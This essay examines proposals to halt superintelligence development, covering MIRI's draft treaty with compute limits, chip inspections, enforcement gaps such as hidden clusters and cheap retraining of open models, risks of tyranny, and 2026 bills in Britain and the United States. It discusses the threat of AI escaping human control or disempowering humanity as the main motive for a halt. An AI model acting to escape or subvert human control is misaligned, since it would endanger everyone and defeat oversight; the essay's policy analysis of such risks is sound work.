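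MIRI adds that the switch could take years to build, so governments should start before they agree on whether to use it. A frightening AI disaster might persuade them to use it, but the catastrophe may come without such a warning. MIRI imagines a short pause first, perhaps only in the United States, as leverage for a wider pause, and then a long moratorium that would still allow narrow AI systems for uses such as medicine.

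Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three other paths the world could take:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project: the government races to build superintelligence and control AI everywhere | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch: governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
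| Threat of sabotage: countries deter one another from building advanced AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt has the lowest or tied-lowest rating in every column, so anyone who accepts these ratings should consider it the safest path, no matter how they rank the four dangers.

But Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. A US national project gets the same Low rating as a halt for the risk from terrorists, and leaving companies alone gets the same Medium rating as a halt for the risk of permanent dictatorship. The case for accepting a halt's drawbacks therefore rests mainly on loss of control and war. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, and their organisation campaigns for a halt.

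### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team outline a possible halt under a coalition led by the United States and China. They attach a draft treaty (2025) with a commentary, and call many of its numbers guesses.

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors couldn't apply that definition directly, because nobody can reliably predict an AI's abilities before training. The treaty would therefore limit the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

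| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Anyone may do it without asking |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that already exists | Banned |

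The 10²⁴ limit is strict. DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.

Governments would have to know where the chips are to enforce these limits. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities open to inspection. Private companies could still own the chips. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

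The treaty would also ban some research, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable AI with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could look for violations by interviewing them, protecting whistleblowers and spying. The United States and China would also each gather their own evidence, so they wouldn't have to trust each other.

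Countries that didn't sign would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country was building superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use unspecified means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. This could lead to the same kind of sabotage that the threat-of-sabotage path relies on, though under an agreed rule.

The halt would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring an alignment field with years of proven success, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under global monitoring. They also suggest that world leaders might want to deal with unemployment and power concentration before ending the halt.

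### How long would the limits hold?

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to track ever smaller clusters to keep the same protection. The next table shows how long it would take before one chip could do what 16 could do when the treaty began. Only the threefold rate comes from their paper.

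| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until one chip can do the work of 16 |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 |
| 1.5 times | 6.8 |
| 1.1 times | 29 |
| 1.05 times | 57 |

For a halt of half a century, the ban on research would have to stop almost all progress. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that without such a ban, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether governments could monitor home computers, and they are sure that doing so would be wrong. A sudden discovery would be harder to deal with than steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven all at once.

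The treaty's technical body could lower the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, though the agency would also consult the member countries when setting limits. Lower limits would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect it to be quite difficult to find fewer than 100.

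By the plan's estimate, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so 100 chips would need about four months. The plan deliberately sets this limit below the level it treats as dangerous, so reaching it would not mean building superintelligence. A run a hundred times larger would take 100 chips about 32 years, 1,000 chips about three years, and 10,000 chips about four months. The plan is therefore fairly secure against small groups as long as algorithms don't improve, but much less secure against a government that hides chips from its own inspectors.

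If leaders suspected that another country was secretly building superintelligence, they might have to choose between trusting the treaty and trying to build it first, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Abandoning the treaty would restart the race it was meant to end.

### What people could still do with existing AI

A halt would leave people with the AI they already have. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than the draft treaty would allow, and had released many of them for anyone to download. According to the treaty's commentary, it isn't feasible to stop people from using these models, only to stop them from making large modifications.

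Small modifications can cause trouble, as Esvelt's cheap retraining of an open model showed. That retraining probably took well below 10²² FLOP, so the treaty wouldn't require permission for it. A government could ban such retraining separately, but inspectors watching large clusters wouldn't see it.

The halt could even increase the total risk from weaker AI, because people would live with that AI for longer. In the earlier example, the chance of misuse that ends civilization was 3% a year until superintelligence arrived. Over a fifty-year halt, that would add up to 78%. If better defences halved the yearly risk every five years, the total would be about 19%. The 3% is invented and probably too high, since most misuse is recoverable. Still, a long halt needs defences that keep improving, and it would give people decades to build them while attackers' AI stayed at much the same level.

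The start date of a halt therefore matters for misuse as well as extinction. A halt in 2023 would have left criminals with GPT-4. If a halt began at the end of 2026, GPT-6 Astra would already exist. OpenAI rates that model "Critical" for cybersecurity, though it can still restrict who uses it.

Existing AI might also be enough for some seizures of power. A leader who only wants advice on how to weaken the courts and rig elections doesn't need a new model. If replacing the army with machines requires AI more capable than today's, a halt would make that harder, but governments could still improve the robots and find new uses for existing models.

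Scher and colleagues say the treaty would help reduce these dangers, but they don't claim it would remove them. They also say humanity could probably survive them in any case.

### Could the enforcers become the danger?

The treaty would create lists of AI researchers, the legal power to stop their work, and inspectors with access to every large cluster of chips. A government could abuse these to spy on its critics or keep useful AI from its rivals. Two governments would also hold vetoes over what everyone else could train.

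In a footnote to its summary, MIRI says there is probably no safe path through advanced AI without some coordination, which would leave fewer parties in control of where AI goes. It considers the risk of permanent authoritarian rule more severe if the halt comes after something like a US national project, when one country already has a decisive advantage. If the international community builds the off switch together, MIRI considers the risk "relatively low". That is more optimistic than Barnett and Scher's table, which rates the halt's lock-in risk Medium. The draft treaty falls between the footnote's two cases, since it begins with two powerful countries and invites others to join.

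Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism more fully. They concede that parts of the treaty could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is worse. If somebody builds an *aligned* superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people at a private company would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear facilities, restrict some nuclear research and carry out extensive surveillance, and that narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries could limit abuse.

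Their comparison with the present course fits poorly with the obedience argument. Someone who gives a superintelligence only a 5% chance of obeying anyone should think tyranny unlikely on the present course, because they expect almost everyone to die. In the running example, the chance of misuse on that course was at most 1.7%. For a halt to stay below that over fifty years, the yearly chance that its enforcers commit serious, lasting abuse would have to be less than about one in 3,000, which would be hard for any government to achieve. On the pessimists' own numbers, a halt probably makes tyranny more likely. The comparison is much stronger for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a superintelligence would obey.

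Pessimists can give a stronger reply by comparing tyranny with extinction. If a halt led to lasting tyranny 20% of the time and racing led to extinction 95% of the time, the halt would do less expected harm unless tyranny was more than 4.75 times as bad as extinction.

### Is stopping impossible?

Amodei's main objection is that nobody could make a halt work. He doubts that anyone could enforce a deal with authoritarian countries, and he argued in January 2026 that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power.

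Scher and colleagues accept part of this. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so they want a global agreement. They disagree about enforcement, because training the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few factories can make. If the recipe is simple and progress comes mostly from computing power, then controlling the chips should control most of the progress.

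Similarly, Amodei's own policy of denying China advanced chips can work only if governments can track where chips go. A treaty would be harder, because China would also have to be able to check on the United States.

One reader of Amodei's essay noticed that he accuses the pessimists of mistaking a vague argument for proof, yet is just as confident that countries can't cooperate, which seems equally hard to predict. The same reader calculated that even a partial success would slow progress considerably. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, freezing computing power alone would make five years of progress take almost twelve. Another reader expected developers to find ways to disguise their work, and doubted that a slowdown would stay stable for more than five to ten years. Even five years would be more than the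 one or two that Amodei now hopes to gain by slowing down.

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop, and they suggest building up to the treaty in stages. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt argues that countries have reached agreements on contentious subjects before, and that no country has an interest in losing control of its military systems.

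Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed principles for American AI laws but again rejected a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him calling one "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he disagrees with the pessimists about more than whether a halt is feasible. If he shared their view of alignment, he would presumably have to look much harder for a way to enforce one.

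### Should one company stop alone?

Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller experiments continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time. A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans.

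A company that pauses alone gains little time directly. If all American companies together could gain only six months by pausing, a single company would gain less, because its American rivals are closer behind it than Chinese companies are. The better argument for stopping alone is that it might change what others do. In the earlier example of a leader who halts after a warning, stopping was worthwhile even if others followed only one time in eight.

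Amodei thinks Anthropic sets a better example by staying in the race. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. This wouldn't work for a company that had stopped hiring people to build advanced AI.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but thinks the downsides are too great, because Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set the example, which pushes others to race too. He also considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. That last point seems right, though it is a stronger argument against trying to lead than against staying in business.

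Company leaders could escape the dilemma if they all promised to stop on the condition that the others did too, but such promises have no effect until somebody can check that everyone else has stopped. An off switch would provide that check. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it.

### What governments had done by December 2026

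Lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed bans on superintelligence within a few weeks of each other. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects the bills to fears of AI escaping human control, but the bans would also cover AI that remains under someone's control.

The British bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, concerns AI that could seriously damage national security by displacing or subverting human authorities. The definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), covers such an AI whether it acts for itself or for a plotter. The bill would also let the government restrict "precursors", the resources that could help someone build such an AI.

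The bill is unlikely to become law. Backbenchers' bills seldom pass without government support, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains. When more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support this one, the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November.

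The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the two stages of the American legislation from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The legislation would first pause work on any AI trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level that MIRI's treaty would ban, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly broke certain provisions. Companies couldn't deploy unreleased systems during the pause, but models already on sale would remain available.

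Critics question whether anyone could apply the ban. The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that surpasses humans across most fields or could disempower humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would also have to judge when a gradual improvement had gone too far. MIRI's limits on computation avoid this problem, but they can ban harmless systems and miss dangerous ones that need little computation.

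The bills had not left committee by early December, and Sanders planned to revive the legislation in January. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, but Trump could veto any bill. Wiblin calculates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party could need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. He thinks Congress is more likely to agree on measures such as preventing the theft of AI models and tightening controls on chip exports to China, which could also strengthen America's position in negotiating a treaty.

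Trump has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a legally unenforceable accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Earlier that month he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That guardrail would not protect against a president who used AI to keep himself in power.

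On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* address both loss of control and misuse by bad actors, but they don't include a halt. The AI Security Institute had told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

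Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, thinks slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* calls for national bans that lead to agreements between pairs of countries and then to worldwide prevention. Those agreements would need inspectors. The American government's centre for AI standards gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so the United States would have to build much of its share of the system for halting AI development from scratch.
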